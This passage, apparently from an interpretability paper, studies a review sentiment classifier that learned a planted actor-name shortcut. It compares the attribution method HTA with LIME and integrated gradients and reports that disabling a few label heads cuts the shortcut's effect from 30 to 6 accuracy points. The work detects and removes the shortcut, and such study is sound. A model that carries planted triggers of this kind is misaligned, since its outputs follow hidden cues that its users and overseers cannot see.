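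HTA works without being given the planted name, so it can also flag other possible shortcuts. In reviews without planted names, it was better than LIME and integrated gradients at finding ratings such as "4/10", a familiar shortcut in this dataset. It gave "10" a higher score than "4", since the rating only becomes clear at the second number. This is also a weakness, because a model may collect the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop, and HTA would then highlight the full stop.

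Disabling the label heads removed most of the shortcut. A misleading name lowered accuracy by 30 points on average before the change and by 6 points after it. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. Almost all of the remaining effect came from negative reviews that named the positively associated actor, where accuracy was still about 11 points lower than with the original name.

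Disabling heads may work less well for other shortcuts, because later heads can sometimes compensate. The classifier also learned the name shortcuts during fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether associations from pre-training depend on a similarly small set of heads.
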